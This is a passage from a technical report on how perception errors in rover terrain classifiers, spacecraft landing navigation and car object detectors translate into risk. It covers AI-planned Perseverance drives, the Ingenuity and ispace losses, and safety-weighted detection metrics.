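At 120 metres per hour, the needless detour takes ten minutes. Driving onto the sand may do no harm, may require a few sols of careful reversing, or may end the mission. For Perseverance, that could mean losing more than a decade of work, because NASA has asked the team to keep it working for that much longer, and JPL has recently requalified its wheels and motors for up to 100 kilometres as a result. But a classifier that marks every route as sandy would keep the rover from driving at all.

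### What the accuracy figures measure

Researchers usually report the share of pixels that a classifier labels correctly. Durai and Doran (2026) report in *MANTLE* that an early network by JPL's Masahiro Ono and colleagues reached 94.9%, but that a shortage of labelled images limited how well it worked on new terrain.

More labels helped later classifiers. The project team reported on Zooniverse, the website where volunteers labelled Mars images for JPL, that an early version of SPOC trained on about 1,000 images matched JPL experts' labels on 40.85% of pixels. A version trained on more than 100,000 volunteer labels matched them on 91.41%. The comparison is rough because the team had to convert the older version's categories, but the gap is large.

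The published error tables are more useful than these totals because they show which classes the software confuses. Each percentage below is a share of the pixels of the true class.

| Classifier | All pixels correct | Sand labelled bedrock | Bedrock labelled sand | Big rock recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ono and colleagues | 91.3% | 12.52% | 1.96% | 13.33% |
| Swan and colleagues, one volunteer's labels per image | 94.97% | 3.23% | 2.54% | 82.83% |
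| Swan and colleagues, several volunteers' labels merged | 96.67% | 5.62% | 0.37% | 93.24% |

Of the two classifiers that Swan and colleagues ran on the same test, the one with the higher total accuracy more often makes the more dangerous error, labelling sand as bedrock. It does this for 5.62% of sand pixels, against 3.23% for the other. Its total is higher partly because it rarely labels soil or bedrock as sand, and those errors only waste time. Choosing between these two classifiers by total accuracy would therefore mean picking the one more likely to send a rover onto sand. However, Swan and colleagues found the comparison between the two ways of preparing labels inconclusive, so another training run might reverse the order.

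Rare classes barely affect the overall score. The 2020 classifier labelled 77.54% of big-rock pixels as bedrock and still scored 91.3%, because big rocks made up only about 3% of the data. This weakness may matter less in practice than it seems, because the two cameras can measure a boulder's shape. Swan and colleagues suggest leaving big rocks to a separate detector that uses height measurements. The cameras can't make up for a mistake about flat sand, which has no distinctive shape to measure.

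The test images were also easier to classify than what a rover sees on Mars. The experts labelled only ground they were confident about, the team removed poor pictures such as those taken near dusk, and the figures for Swan and colleagues' classifiers count only pixels on which three experts agreed. A classifier probably makes mistakes most often on ground that experts disagree about.

Changing the dataset can affect accuracy more than changing the network. *Deep Learning Based Semantic Segmentation for Mars Rover Terrain* reports that one type of network reached 99% accuracy on the AI4Mars images and 87% on the LabelMars images, which are sorted into about 20 geological categories of terrain.

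Newer papers often use mean intersection over union, which applies the overlap measure used for boxes to each terrain class and averages the results, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Lee and Chen (2026), in *nnMNet*, report 88.24% on real images from Curiosity, and 86.61% and 83.25% on two sets of computer-generated images, where the labels come from the simulated scene and so have no human mistakes. They warn that many recent networks shrink images to save computation and so lose small rocks and gravel, which matter to a rover's safety.

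Durai and Doran trained a network to outline boulders in Curiosity's pictures. It scored an overlap of 0.753 on pictures from the same period of Martian days as its training images and 0.735 on later ones. The small drop is encouraging, because a rover always drives into terrain that is not in its network's training images. Their other headline figure, 92.56%, measures how well the network sorts orbital images into seven landforms, such as craters and dunes, so it has little bearing on driving.

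### Why pixel accuracy is not the chance of losing the rover

Suppose 20 pixels cover a patch of sand and the classifier labels 5.62% of sand pixels as bedrock. If the errors were independent, the chance of mislabeling all 20 would be 0.0562²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁵. If all the pixels in a patch tend to be mislabeled together because the whole patch looks like rock, the chance could be as high as 5.62%, or about one patch in 18, even though the pixel accuracy is the same.

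Errors of this kind cluster on Mars. Maimone and colleagues report that visual odometry has succeeded 99.83% of the time over Perseverance's mission. But in late 2024 the rover crossed a 75-metre stretch so bland that the software could hardly find a point to follow. The software failed 34 times there, which was 42% of all its failures in more than 42 kilometres of driving. That was one failure every 2.2 metres, compared with about one every 900 metres elsewhere. Visual odometry is conventional software, but a neural network using the same pictures would have just as little detail to work with.

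The route planner makes classification errors more harmful because it favors ground marked as easy to cross. If the classifier wrongly marks a patch of sand this way, the planner is more likely to send the rover across it. The share of misclassified ground can therefore be higher along the route than in the image.

On the other hand, a rover that drives onto sand isn't yet lost. Its software compares how far the wheels have turned with how far the rover has moved. The shortfall is called slip: at 94% slip, the wheels turn through 100 metres of travel for every 6 metres of progress. If slip goes above a limit, the rover stops and waits for its operators. The chance of losing it on a given drive is then roughly a product:

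P(loss) = P(route meets a trap) × P(software misreads it) × P(slip check stops the rover too late) × P(rover cannot get out)

Each factor assumes that the earlier events have happened. A classifier's test score is relevant only to the misreading, and even there it is based on individual pixels, while the rover's safety depends on whole patches. The other factors depend on the landing region, the slip limits and the wheels. On the bland stretch, for example, where the ground was firm, the team let the rover drive up to 20 metres between successful slip checks because, according to its mechanical specifications, it can still free itself after turning its wheels that far without moving forward.

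Even correct terrain labels may not be enough to predict how well a rover's wheels will grip. In September and October 2024, Perseverance began climbing out of Jezero Crater by a slope called Summerland Trail. The team expected an easy drive because the ground looked like loose soil that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. But the wheels got very little grip, and drives repeatedly ended early. The operators got the rover up by driving across the slope and backwards until it reached ground with exposed rocks. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, and the scientists gave up on the bedrock they had wanted to study.

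A network that labelled Summerland Trail "soil" would have been correct by the standard of any test set and still have misled the planner. *SlipNet* (2024) addresses this problem with software that predicts slip from camera images and wheel sensors, and reclassifies terrain as the rover drives over it. The rover has to slip a little before the software can correct the label, which is acceptable if the rover won't get stuck in the first metre of a patch.

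### Two drives planned by a language model

Anthropic's Claude, which planned Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, is a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and produces text. Engineers at JPL gave it the slope data, the orbital images from the HiRISE camera, and material from their years of driving the rover. The model identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then joined ten-metre segments into a path, revised it in several rounds, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

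The engineers ran the plan through the rover's virtual replica and also compared it with pictures that Perseverance had taken from the ground, which Claude had not received. These pictures showed more clearly the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor along the route, and the rover drivers split the route there into shorter segments than Claude had. Anthropic calls this and the other changes minor. NASA says that the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but this describes the first draft better than the plan that went to Mars.

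The correction is an example of a perception error at the planning stage. The orbital images lacked detail about the kind of hazard that had ended Spirit's travels, and people with better images caught the error. Nobody knows whether the original route would have caused trouble.

Once the commands reached Mars, Claude had no further part, and AutoNav steered the rover between waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reconstructs the second drive and shows the height map that the rover's software built as it drove, along with the alternative paths it compared from moment to moment. If Claude had put a waypoint in front of a boulder, different software using different data would therefore have checked the route again. The height map would not have shown the danger of a waypoint in soft, flat sand, which would have left only the slip check to catch it.

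Two successful drives are weak evidence about reliability, particularly as engineers reviewed and changed the plans, but they show that the method can work with the usual checks. According to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, the engineers estimate that the method will halve route-planning time. If planners used the saved time to send more drives and reviewed each one less closely, the drives would be less safe, as Uber's car was when its operators came to trust it.

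### Why a descent cannot pause

A rover can stop when its perception is uncertain, but a lander is falling and must burn fuel even to stay in place. For each second it hovers, its engines must cancel the speed gravity would add, which is 1.6 metres per second on the Moon and 3.7 on Mars. A lander with enough spare fuel to change its speed by 60 metres per second could therefore hover for about 37 seconds above the Moon or 16 seconds above Mars. Earlier in a Mars landing, while it is behind a heat shield or under a parachute, it can't hover at all.

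During the descent, the software has to determine where the lander is and whether the ground below is safe. Terrain-relative navigation finds the lander's position. Before launch, engineers store a map made from orbital images. On the way down, a camera photographs the ground, and software looks for landmarks that match the map. It calculates the lander's position from several matches, and the guidance software steers towards a place that the map marks as safe. Perseverance landed this way in February 2021, using conventional image matching.

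A wrong landmark match is hard to notice because the map and the steering are both correct. The lander can still be hundreds of metres from where its software places it, and the "safe" spot may be a boulder field. Designers therefore have the software look for many landmarks that agree with one another and reject any that don't.

Orbital images are too coarse to show everything that can tip a lander over. HiRISE images have a resolution of about 25 centimetres per pixel, so a boulder one metre across is only about four pixels wide. A lander with hazard detection therefore scans the site with lidar or a camera in the last part of the descent, marks rocks and steep slopes, and picks a clear spot within reach.

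Missed obstacles and false alarms have different consequences for a lander than for a car on a street. If the software misses a boulder, a leg may come down on it, while a false alarm makes the lander fly a little further and use some fuel. Many false alarms can be dangerous, because they may rule out every landing spot within reach, and the lander still has to come down somewhere. A rover with no route left would wait for its operators.

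Other close approaches give a spacecraft more chance to recover from an error. A capsule docking with a space station can usually hold its distance or back away if its sensors give conflicting readings. A small asteroid's gravity is so weak that a probe can fire its thrusters to move away and try again later.

Spacecraft already use vision to guide landings and detect hazards, according to the survey of earlier work in *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026). Neural networks are at an earlier stage. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) cites studies in which learned guidance performed competitively in simulated descents. But a simulation includes only the terrain and sensor faults that its designers thought to add, and an omission can lead to the loss of a lander.

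### A helicopter and a lander lost to wrong estimates

The clearest documented cases of a spacecraft misjudging its position or motion near the ground involved conventional algorithms, not neural networks. When flight software acts on a wrong estimate, the consequences are the same whatever kind of program produced it, so these cases show what a neural network's error could lead to, though not how often networks fail.

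Ingenuity was a small helicopter that made 72 flights on Mars. Its navigation system tracked visual features on the ground with a downward-looking camera, and its designers had planned for flat, pebbly terrain and no more than five flights. By its last flight, on 18 January 2024, it was over steep sand ripples with few features. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives this account:

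- The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began to descend 19 seconds into the flight.
- At about 20 seconds, the software could no longer find enough features to track.
- By 32 seconds it was on the ground, with communications lost.

Photographs suggest that Ingenuity landed with a high sideways speed. All four of its blades snapped, most likely because the hard impact on a slope made the helicopter pitch and roll, and the sudden movement put more load on the spinning blades than they could bear. According to SpaceNews, Håvard Grip, its first pilot, told reporters that bland terrain was the root cause, "possibly in combination with high local slopes".

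Perseverance had the same problem on its bland 75 metres. When its visual odometry failed, the rover stopped and the team had time to write a new plan, whereas Ingenuity had about 12 seconds left in the air. A better algorithm, possibly a neural network, might have found more features in the sand, but no program can measure motion from an image with no features to track. Another sensor, or a decision not to fly there, would have been a surer remedy.

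The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander on 26 April 2023. The lander had a sensor that measured its height and software that kept a running estimate of it. On the way to the landing site, the lander flew over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the measured height rose sharply. The measurement was correct, but ispace had included a filter that rejected any reading too far from the estimate, to protect the lander against a broken sensor. The filter classified the sudden change as a sensor fault, and the software stopped using the sensor's readings from then on (ispace, 2023).

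The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second and was upright, as planned, but its estimated height was zero when it was actually about 5 kilometres up. At that speed, reaching the ground would have taken more than 80 minutes, longer than the hour or so set aside for the entire descent. The lander kept sinking slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. An object that falls 5 kilometres on the Moon hits the ground at about 127 metres per second, or 460 km/h.

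The trouble behind this loss began years earlier, when ispace changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. It ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The filter was safe over gentle ground but dangerous over a cliff, much as Uber's rule about relabelled objects was dangerous for somebody walking across a road. Distance had little to do with the loss, since a signal takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon.

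A neural network could easily supply the height to such a filter or judge whether the sensor is faulty. The filter would have thrown out a network's correct height in the same way, and a network judging the sensor would have needed examples of cliffs in its training.

### What neural networks do in spaceflight today

A network's place in the mission largely determines what its errors can cost.

| Role | Flown or working example | What can catch an error | Likely cost of an error |
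|---|---|---|---|
| Planning on Earth | Claude's routes for Perseverance; SPOC's terrain labels for Curiosity's operators | Engineers and simulations, before anything goes to Mars | Planning time, if they catch it |
| Advice on board | Phi-Sat-1 (2020), which picks out cloudy pictures | Later review, but only of the pictures it sends | Lost data |
| Control on board, with little at stake | A small satellite that turns to face the Moon (2026) | The satellite's operators, afterwards | A badly aimed camera |
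| Flight-critical control | No lander or rover in Lupu and colleagues' list of flown missions | Only other software, in time to matter | The craft |

Spacecraft have carried neural networks in advisory roles since at least 2004, when the French satellite DEMETER launched with a small network to process measurements of waves. Phi-Sat-1 detects clouds with a neural network so that it can use its limited radio time to send useful pictures. If the network labels a clear picture as cloudy and the satellite discards it, nobody on the ground learns of the mistake, but the error doesn't harm the satellite.

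Lupu and colleagues went further by using a network's output to turn a spacecraft. Their satellite, about the size of a shoebox, orbits roughly 500 kilometres above Earth and carries a thermal camera. The team sent up labels from Earth, and the satellite trained a segmentation network on its own graphics processor, which they believe was a first for a free-flying spacecraft. The network then marked the Moon's pixels in the camera's images. Software used those pixels to calculate the Moon's position and sent the control system the direction to turn. The process then repeated with new images. The team ran 12 experiments over about a year.

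The network had real control in space, but its task was easy and low-risk. The Moon is far easier to distinguish from a dark sky than sand is from bedrock, and the satellite has no engine, so a wrong answer could not have changed its orbit. Lupu and colleagues present it as a technology demonstration. They see no fundamental reason to keep such methods out of space, provided that engineers test them rigorously and can, at a reasonable cost, limit the ways they fail.

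Limited computing power has been one obstacle to using neural networks on spacecraft. Perseverance's main computer runs at 200 megahertz and has 256 megabytes of memory, far less than a cheap phone. Some missions have begun to use faster commercial chips, though these are more vulnerable to radiation damage. Proving that a network is reliable enough is harder than fitting it on a chip.

### Does more time make reliability easier?

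Rech suggested in 2022 that having time to repeat a computation may make reliability easier to achieve in space, and Perseverance has provided a good test of this. On 2 February 2026, after driving 159 metres, the rover worked out its position by matching pictures of its surroundings to an orbital map. The commercial phone-type processor it used had some unreliable memory, so JPL had the rover repeat the calculation and accept an answer only if two runs agreed to within about 10 centimetres. The first run failed because of a memory error. The next two gave identical positions, and the rover accepted the result.

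Maimone and colleagues say that each such calculation takes minutes. A car at 50 km/h would travel more than 800 metres in one minute, so it could never wait that long. A rover that has stopped at the end of a drive loses almost nothing by waiting a few extra minutes, so Rech's argument holds up well in this case.

Repetition protects against random computer errors, but not against a network that has learned something wrong, because the network will give the same picture of sand the same wrong label every time. A rover with enough time can deal with that kind of error by stopping, taking pictures from another angle, testing the ground with its wheels, or waiting a day for people to look. The operators took several weeks on Summerland Trail.

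The argument applies much less to a lander. In Ingenuity's last 12 seconds, a fast enough computer could have repeated each calculation many times, which might have exposed a flipped bit. But every repetition would still have found too few features in the sand, and the helicopter could not stop and look again.

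## Which detection errors do the most harm

Ingenuity crashed because its vision software failed once to track the ground, but a car usually keeps driving despite frequent errors by its object detector. Kaul and colleagues ran three detection systems on two large sets of recorded driving and found that between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the levels of braking or steering effort that the researchers had set as critical. Engineers need to find the remaining errors, but standard test scores help little because they weight all errors equally.

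### What the standard score counts

Researchers usually rank detectors by mean average precision (mAP). It combines the precision and recall that a detector reaches at different confidence thresholds. The average precision (AP) for one class of object is

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the nth threshold. In the street scene at dusk, the shadow scored 0.47 as a pedestrian and the real pedestrian scored 0.44. Once the threshold is low enough to include her, only half of the reported pedestrians exist, so AP for pedestrians is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Averaging AP over all classes gives mAP. Because mAP covers the whole range of thresholds, a good value doesn't guarantee good behaviour at the one threshold a car uses.

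Many testers match boxes to real objects by intersection over union (IoU). The nuScenes benchmark, built from 1,000 twenty-second recordings in Boston and Singapore, instead uses the distance between box centres, because a small position error can reduce a pedestrian's IoU to zero (*nuScenes*, 2019). It calculates average precision (AP) with distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages the results (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026). Mean AP (mAP) makes up half of the overall nuScenes score, and the other half measures the accuracy of the matched boxes' position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes.

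Suppose a street contains five cars and five pedestrians. Detector A misses a parked car 50 metres away, and detector B misses a child 10 metres ahead. Each detects the other nine objects and has no false positives.

| | Precision | Recall | AP, cars | AP, pedestrians | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A (misses the parked car) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Detector B (misses the child) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

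If the car is travelling at 8 metres per second (29 km/h), it must brake at 3.2 m/s² straight away to stop short of the child, but it can drive past the parked car without braking.

### Weighting errors by position and movement

Ceccarelli and Montecchi proposed in 2022 that each object should count according to how much it matters to the car. Their object criticality model uses three quantities: the object's distance *d*, the closest distance *r* at which it will pass if both keep their present speed and direction, and the time *t* until that happens. The tester chooses a maximum for each, beyond which it no longer counts:

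κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d / D_max)²)

κ_r = max(0, 1 − (r / R_max)²)

κ_t = max(0, 1 − (t / T_max)²)

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

The combined weight κ runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 if any of the three does. It is not a probability of collision. Here are the weights for the two missed objects, with the parked car 4 metres to the side of the moving car's path. Both settings come from Ceccarelli and Montecchi's experiments.

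| D_max, R_max, T_max | Child | Parked car |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m, 20 m, 8 s | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 25 m, 5 m, 2 s | 1.00 | 0.36 |

With a maximum passing distance of 20 metres, the model counts passing 4 metres from an object almost as much as hitting it. With a maximum of 5 metres, it separates the two clearly. Whoever chooses these maximum values therefore makes much of the safety judgement.

Weighted recall uses these weights instead of object counts. If the other eight objects in the street have a total weight of 3 in the 5-metre setting, detector A's weighted recall is 4 / 4.36 = 0.92 and detector B's is 3.36 / 4.36 = 0.77. False alarms are also weighted, so a phantom object lowers precision more when it appears close to the car or on a collision course with it.

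Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine detectors on cars only, using 1,500 combinations of maximum values. When a box had to lie within half a metre of the real car, ranking the detectors by weighted AP gave a different order from ranking them by ordinary AP in 567 combinations. With a limit of 4 metres, the order differed in 1,425. These counts overstate the difference between the two rankings, because many of the detectors had almost the same score to begin with. With a limit of 1 metre, for example, the top two had ordinary APs of 0.837 and 0.835 and weighted APs of 0.877 and 0.881, which reversed their order. The model is more useful for finding dangerous misses than for choosing between two detectors with such similar scores.

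The model also does not account for what the object is, so it gives a child and a van on the same course the same weight. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, first published in 2020, presents a metric that includes the damage a collision could cause.

### Scoring the change in the planned path

Instead of writing a formula for importance, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a motion planner determine it. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds or so, given the map and the objects around it. The network divides the road into squares of 30 centimetres and gives each a probability. To score a detector, they run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and add up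 the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

PKL = Σ over future times of D_KL(P ‖ Q), with D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

P is the set of probabilities with the true objects and Q the set with the detected ones. A perfect detector scores zero.

In a simplified example with two possible actions, suppose the planner assigns a 90% probability to stopping and 10% to driving on when the child is in the data, but 5% and 95% when the child is removed. The difference is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.95) ≈ 2.4. If removing the parked car only lowers the probability of stopping from 5% to 4%, the difference is about 0.001.

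When Philion and colleagues applied the measure to a leading detector of the time, most of the worst-scoring moments involved phantom objects close to the car. In the worst, a false box made a truck ahead appear to be reversing, and the planner predicted that the car would stop. Several phantom pedestrians on a pavement barely affected the score while the car waited at a light. The team also showed people pairs of flawed detections that their measure and the nuScenes score ranked differently, and asked which was more dangerous. Of 730 answers, 79% matched the planning-based measure's ranking. However, the respondents were online workers, and some of their comments suggest that they misunderstood the task.

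A detection error that changes the car's path more doesn't always do more harm. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) give the example of a traffic cone that the detector puts in the wrong place. The car may make a long detour around nothing, which wastes time, or swerve slightly and hit the real cone. The detour changes the path more, but the collision is worse. They therefore measure how far an error shifts the planner's own estimate of the benefits and drawbacks of each possible action.

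Under their measure, failing to detect a distant obstacle can be worse than failing to detect a nearer one. In one test, a car drives at 14 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at no more than 4 m/s², so it needs about 30 metres to stop. Missing the obstacle at 30 metres gets the worst score, because at 20 or 25 metres the car can no longer avoid a collision. This scoring is right only if all collisions are equally harmful. A car that detected the obstacle at 20 metres would still slow from 50 km/h to roughly 32 km/h before hitting it, which could decide whether a pedestrian survives.

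### Which measures predict collisions

In the first direct comparison, plain accuracy predicted crashes better than measures designed to account for the planner, contrary to what one would expect. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 trained detectors into the same simulated car and had each drive 36 busy routes of about 1.5 kilometres. They then calculated each measure's correlation with the number of collisions.

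| Measure | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| AP with nearer objects weighted more | 0.955 |
| nuScenes score | 0.907 |
| Ordinary AP | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.653 |

The two planning-based measures in this comparison are plain distances between paths, so the result isn't direct evidence against the more elaborate measures of Philion and colleagues or Li and Yang. With 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 is about 0.44 to 0.92, and the detectors were less independent than 16 separate designs because they were eight designs at two stages of training each. But the good result for distance weighting is plausible, and the weighting takes almost no computation. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute the measures for a detector and three days to test it in the simulator.

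More recent work concentrates on errors that make an object seem farther away or smaller than it is. Ordinary position error penalises a box one metre too near as much as a box one metre too far, although only the far one leads the car to brake too late. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts a box as an unsafe error if it lies too far behind the real object's nearest surface. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, lower a detector's score if its boxes fail to cover the objects as seen from the car or place them too far away. In the team's earlier simulations, a combination of this measure and the nuScenes score correlated at 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mAP.

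That 0.699 is well below the 0.903 that Schreier and colleagues found for ordinary AP, so the value of any measure evidently varies with the detectors, the planner and the simulated traffic. Liao and colleagues also used the idea in training. They gave more weight to errors on the near side of an object when training a network that plans a path directly from camera images, and its collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

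### When to brake for an uncertain object

A developer who knows what each error costs can work out how confident the car must be before it brakes. Let *p* be the probability that a reported pedestrian is real, C_miss the cost of driving on when she is there, and C_false the cost of braking when she is not. Driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. The car should brake when

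p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

p × (C_miss + C_false) > C_false

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for braking is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. At that threshold, the car in the street at dusk would brake for both the pedestrian and the shadow. If a miss does 9,999 times as much harm, which doesn't seem excessive when a life is at stake, the threshold drops to 0.01%.

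The rule assumes that braking prevents the collision and does no harm when the pedestrian is real. In Li and Yang's slightly different example, hitting a cone does 10 units of harm and hard braking does 5, whether or not the cone is in the way. Braking is then worthwhile only if the probability of a collision exceeds 50%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how quickly the threshold rises when hitting the obstacle does little harm and the braking is harsh.

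### Why a 1% threshold fails on the road

At a probability of exactly 1%, 99 of every 100 stops are unnecessary. The rule allows this because it assumes that each stop does a fixed amount of harm, independent of the others. On a real road, the stops may come so often that the car can't make progress, and drivers behind it have to react to each one.

Kaul and colleagues measured how many phantoms a low threshold lets through. They kept every detection with a score above 0.1, ten times the 1% in the example, and tested on 150 nuScenes recordings totaling 50 minutes of driving. One laser-based detector, CenterPoint, produced 40,172 separate phantom cars, about 13 per second.

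Most of these phantoms wouldn't make a car brake, and estimates of the number that would make it brake vary enormously. Kaul and colleagues count a phantom as critical if avoiding it would take at least 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h) off the car's speed. With a cautious check, which includes anything that could conceivably reach the car, the three systems together produced 12,562 critical phantom cars and trucks, or 1.4 per second for each system. This check ignores lanes, so it includes phantoms on the opposite side of the road. With a stricter check, which assumes that everything keeps moving as it is, only 99 remained, about one every 90 seconds for each system. Even that rate of needless braking would make a car hard to put on the road.

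Sudden phantoms can also produce violent manoeuvres. In Li and Yang's tests of a detector from their company's own cars, one false object led the planner to choose a path with a jerk of 76 m/s³; they give the usual limit as about 1 m/s³. Needless braking can also be dangerous. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to the strictest, D. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that some types of unintended braking fall under ASIL C. C_false therefore has to include the risk of a crash from behind as well as discomfort and delay. Too many phantoms can also cause harm by making developers distrust the detector. In Tempe, Uber's car delayed emergency braking by one second because the company feared false alarms.

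A confidence score of 0.01 does not necessarily mean a 1% chance that the object is real. If only one in 10,000 detections with that score is real, the car should ignore them even when a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. Developers have to compare scores with how often the objects turn out to exist, and adjust the scores to match. Kaul and colleagues also warn that the same score threshold gives different detectors different balances of misses and false alarms. At the same threshold of 0.1, BEVFusion, which combines laser and camera data, produced only 3,440 phantom cars, but it missed 3,865 real ones at some point, compared with CenterPoint's 3,554.

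The threshold rule can still work if the harm it assigns to each error depends on the situation. Missing an object far from the car's path does almost no harm, so the threshold for reacting to it can be near certainty, while the threshold for the area ahead stays low. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's results support this. For one detector, precision quickly fell towards zero as ordinary recall rose, but when they weighted objects by criticality, some settings gave a recall of at least 0.9 with a precision above 0.8.

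The car can also match its response to the strength of the evidence that someone is ahead. Easing off the accelerator does very little harm if nobody is there, so weak evidence is enough to justify it, while emergency braking requires stronger evidence. Slowing gently also gives the detector time to collect more images before the car has to decide.

### Wrong labels that change what the car expects

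Under the nuScenes rules, a wrong label counts as both a miss and a false alarm, whether the detector has called a car a truck or a child a traffic cone. On the road, a wrong label matters when it changes how the car expects the object to behave, or how the car must behave towards it. Some invented cases show the difference.

| Real object | Label | What changes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
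| Car in the next lane | Truck | Almost nothing; both follow the lane | Harmless if the box is the right size |
| Traffic cone | Barrier | Nothing; both stay where they are | Harmless |
| Person standing at the kerb | Post | The car no longer expects a step into the road | Too little caution |
| Motorcycle | Bicycle | The car expects a lower speed | It may pull out in front |
| Stopped school bus | Truck | The car no longer has to wait | It passes while children cross |

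The planner's design can make a usually harmless labeling error dangerous, as happened in Tempe, where the system discarded the pedestrian's past movement each time it changed the label. Developers can test for this by changing a label in recorded data, keeping the bounding box the same, and checking whether the predicted or planned path changes.

The planning-based measure of Philion and colleagues can't reveal wrong class labels in its original form. Its planner receives three map layers and the outlines of all detected objects at each of five moments, but not the objects' classes. If a detector labelled a child as a traffic cone, the score would stay the same as long as the box did. Revealing the error would require a planner that uses classes.

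### Misses that last

A detector that misses a stopped vehicle in 10 of 100 images has a recall of 0.9, whether it misses every tenth image or ten in a row. Isolated misses do little harm, because a tracker can estimate the vehicle's position until the next image. At ten images per second, ten consecutive misses last a full second, in which a car approaching at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. If the car is 34 metres from the vehicle when the misses begin, the deceleration needed to stop in time rises from 2.8 to 4.8 m/s² before the detector detects the vehicle.

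*EPSM* (2025) proposes a safety score of the same name and gives an example from an intersection. For 28 images, a detector fails to report a car approaching from the left on a collision course. The safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two cars get closer. The F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout because the detector keeps finding most of the other objects.

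A long miss is dangerous mainly while the distance to the missed object is shrinking. In one of Kaul and colleagues' recordings, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the braking needed never exceeded 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. The human driver could see the vehicle, however, and a car that relied on the detector might not have slowed.

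Duration matters for false alarms as well. Kaul and colleagues multiply the average braking a phantom car requires by the time it lasts. A phantom that required only 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while one that required 6.4 m/s² for a second and a half scored 9.5 m/s. One detection system with 36,239 phantoms had a higher total score than CenterPoint with 40,172, because its phantoms lasted longer. The scores don't predict how much speed a car would lose, because the recorded cars don't slow down in response to the error. The worst phantom scored 200 m/s, which is far faster than any of the cars was driving.

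Developers often filter out phantoms by waiting until an object has persisted. Schreier and colleagues passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive images. At 20 laser scans per second this takes up to 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.8 metres. The delay is short and worth accepting to remove phantoms that flicker, but it also slows the response to a child who steps out from behind a van. The filter also fails to remove long-lasting phantoms, such as one in Kaul and colleagues' recordings that lasted for 19 seconds.

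### Assumed planners and assumed costs

All these measures depend on assumptions about how the car drives and how bad each outcome is. A different planner might brake earlier or rely on different objects, and the same detection error would then get a different score. When given the true objects within view of the cameras, one planner in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) completed 89.7% of 16-second test drives without an at-fault collision, rule violation or other failure, while another completed only 56.8%. A measure based on the weaker planner would partly reflect that planner's own mistakes.

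Li and Yang accept that the scores depend on the planner. They recommend testing a planner thoroughly before using it to judge perception, and comparing scores only if they come from the same planner. This works well for a company choosing a detector for its own car, because the company wants to know how errors affect the planner it will use. It is much less useful to a regulator who has to compare cars from different companies.

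Measures based on distance and geometry don't need a planner, but they still depend on assumptions. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's maximum values are assumptions about what is relevant. Schreier and colleagues showed that distance weighting predicts collisions, but they used a single planner, which they name as a limitation. Plain mAP has hidden assumptions too, since it penalizes a missed child and a missed parked car equally, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate of relevance.

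The practical response is to repeat the evaluation with several planners and a range of weights for each type of error. If detector B does worse than detector A in every case, the exact weights don't matter. In a small example from *Beyond the Benchmark*, an improvement to three detectors raised the success rate of the better planner with all three, and of the weaker planner with two. If the ranking changes with the weights, more test data won't settle it, and somebody has to decide how much needless braking is acceptable to prevent one collision.

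## How possible harm is turned into a required error rate

The car industry decides which errors deserve the most effort using a procedure in ISO 26262 called hazard analysis and risk assessment, which starts before anyone chooses a detector. A team lists the ways the whole vehicle could behave dangerously, places each in a traffic situation and grades it. The higher the grade, the more strictly engineers must develop every part that could cause that behaviour.

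### A pedestrian between parked cars

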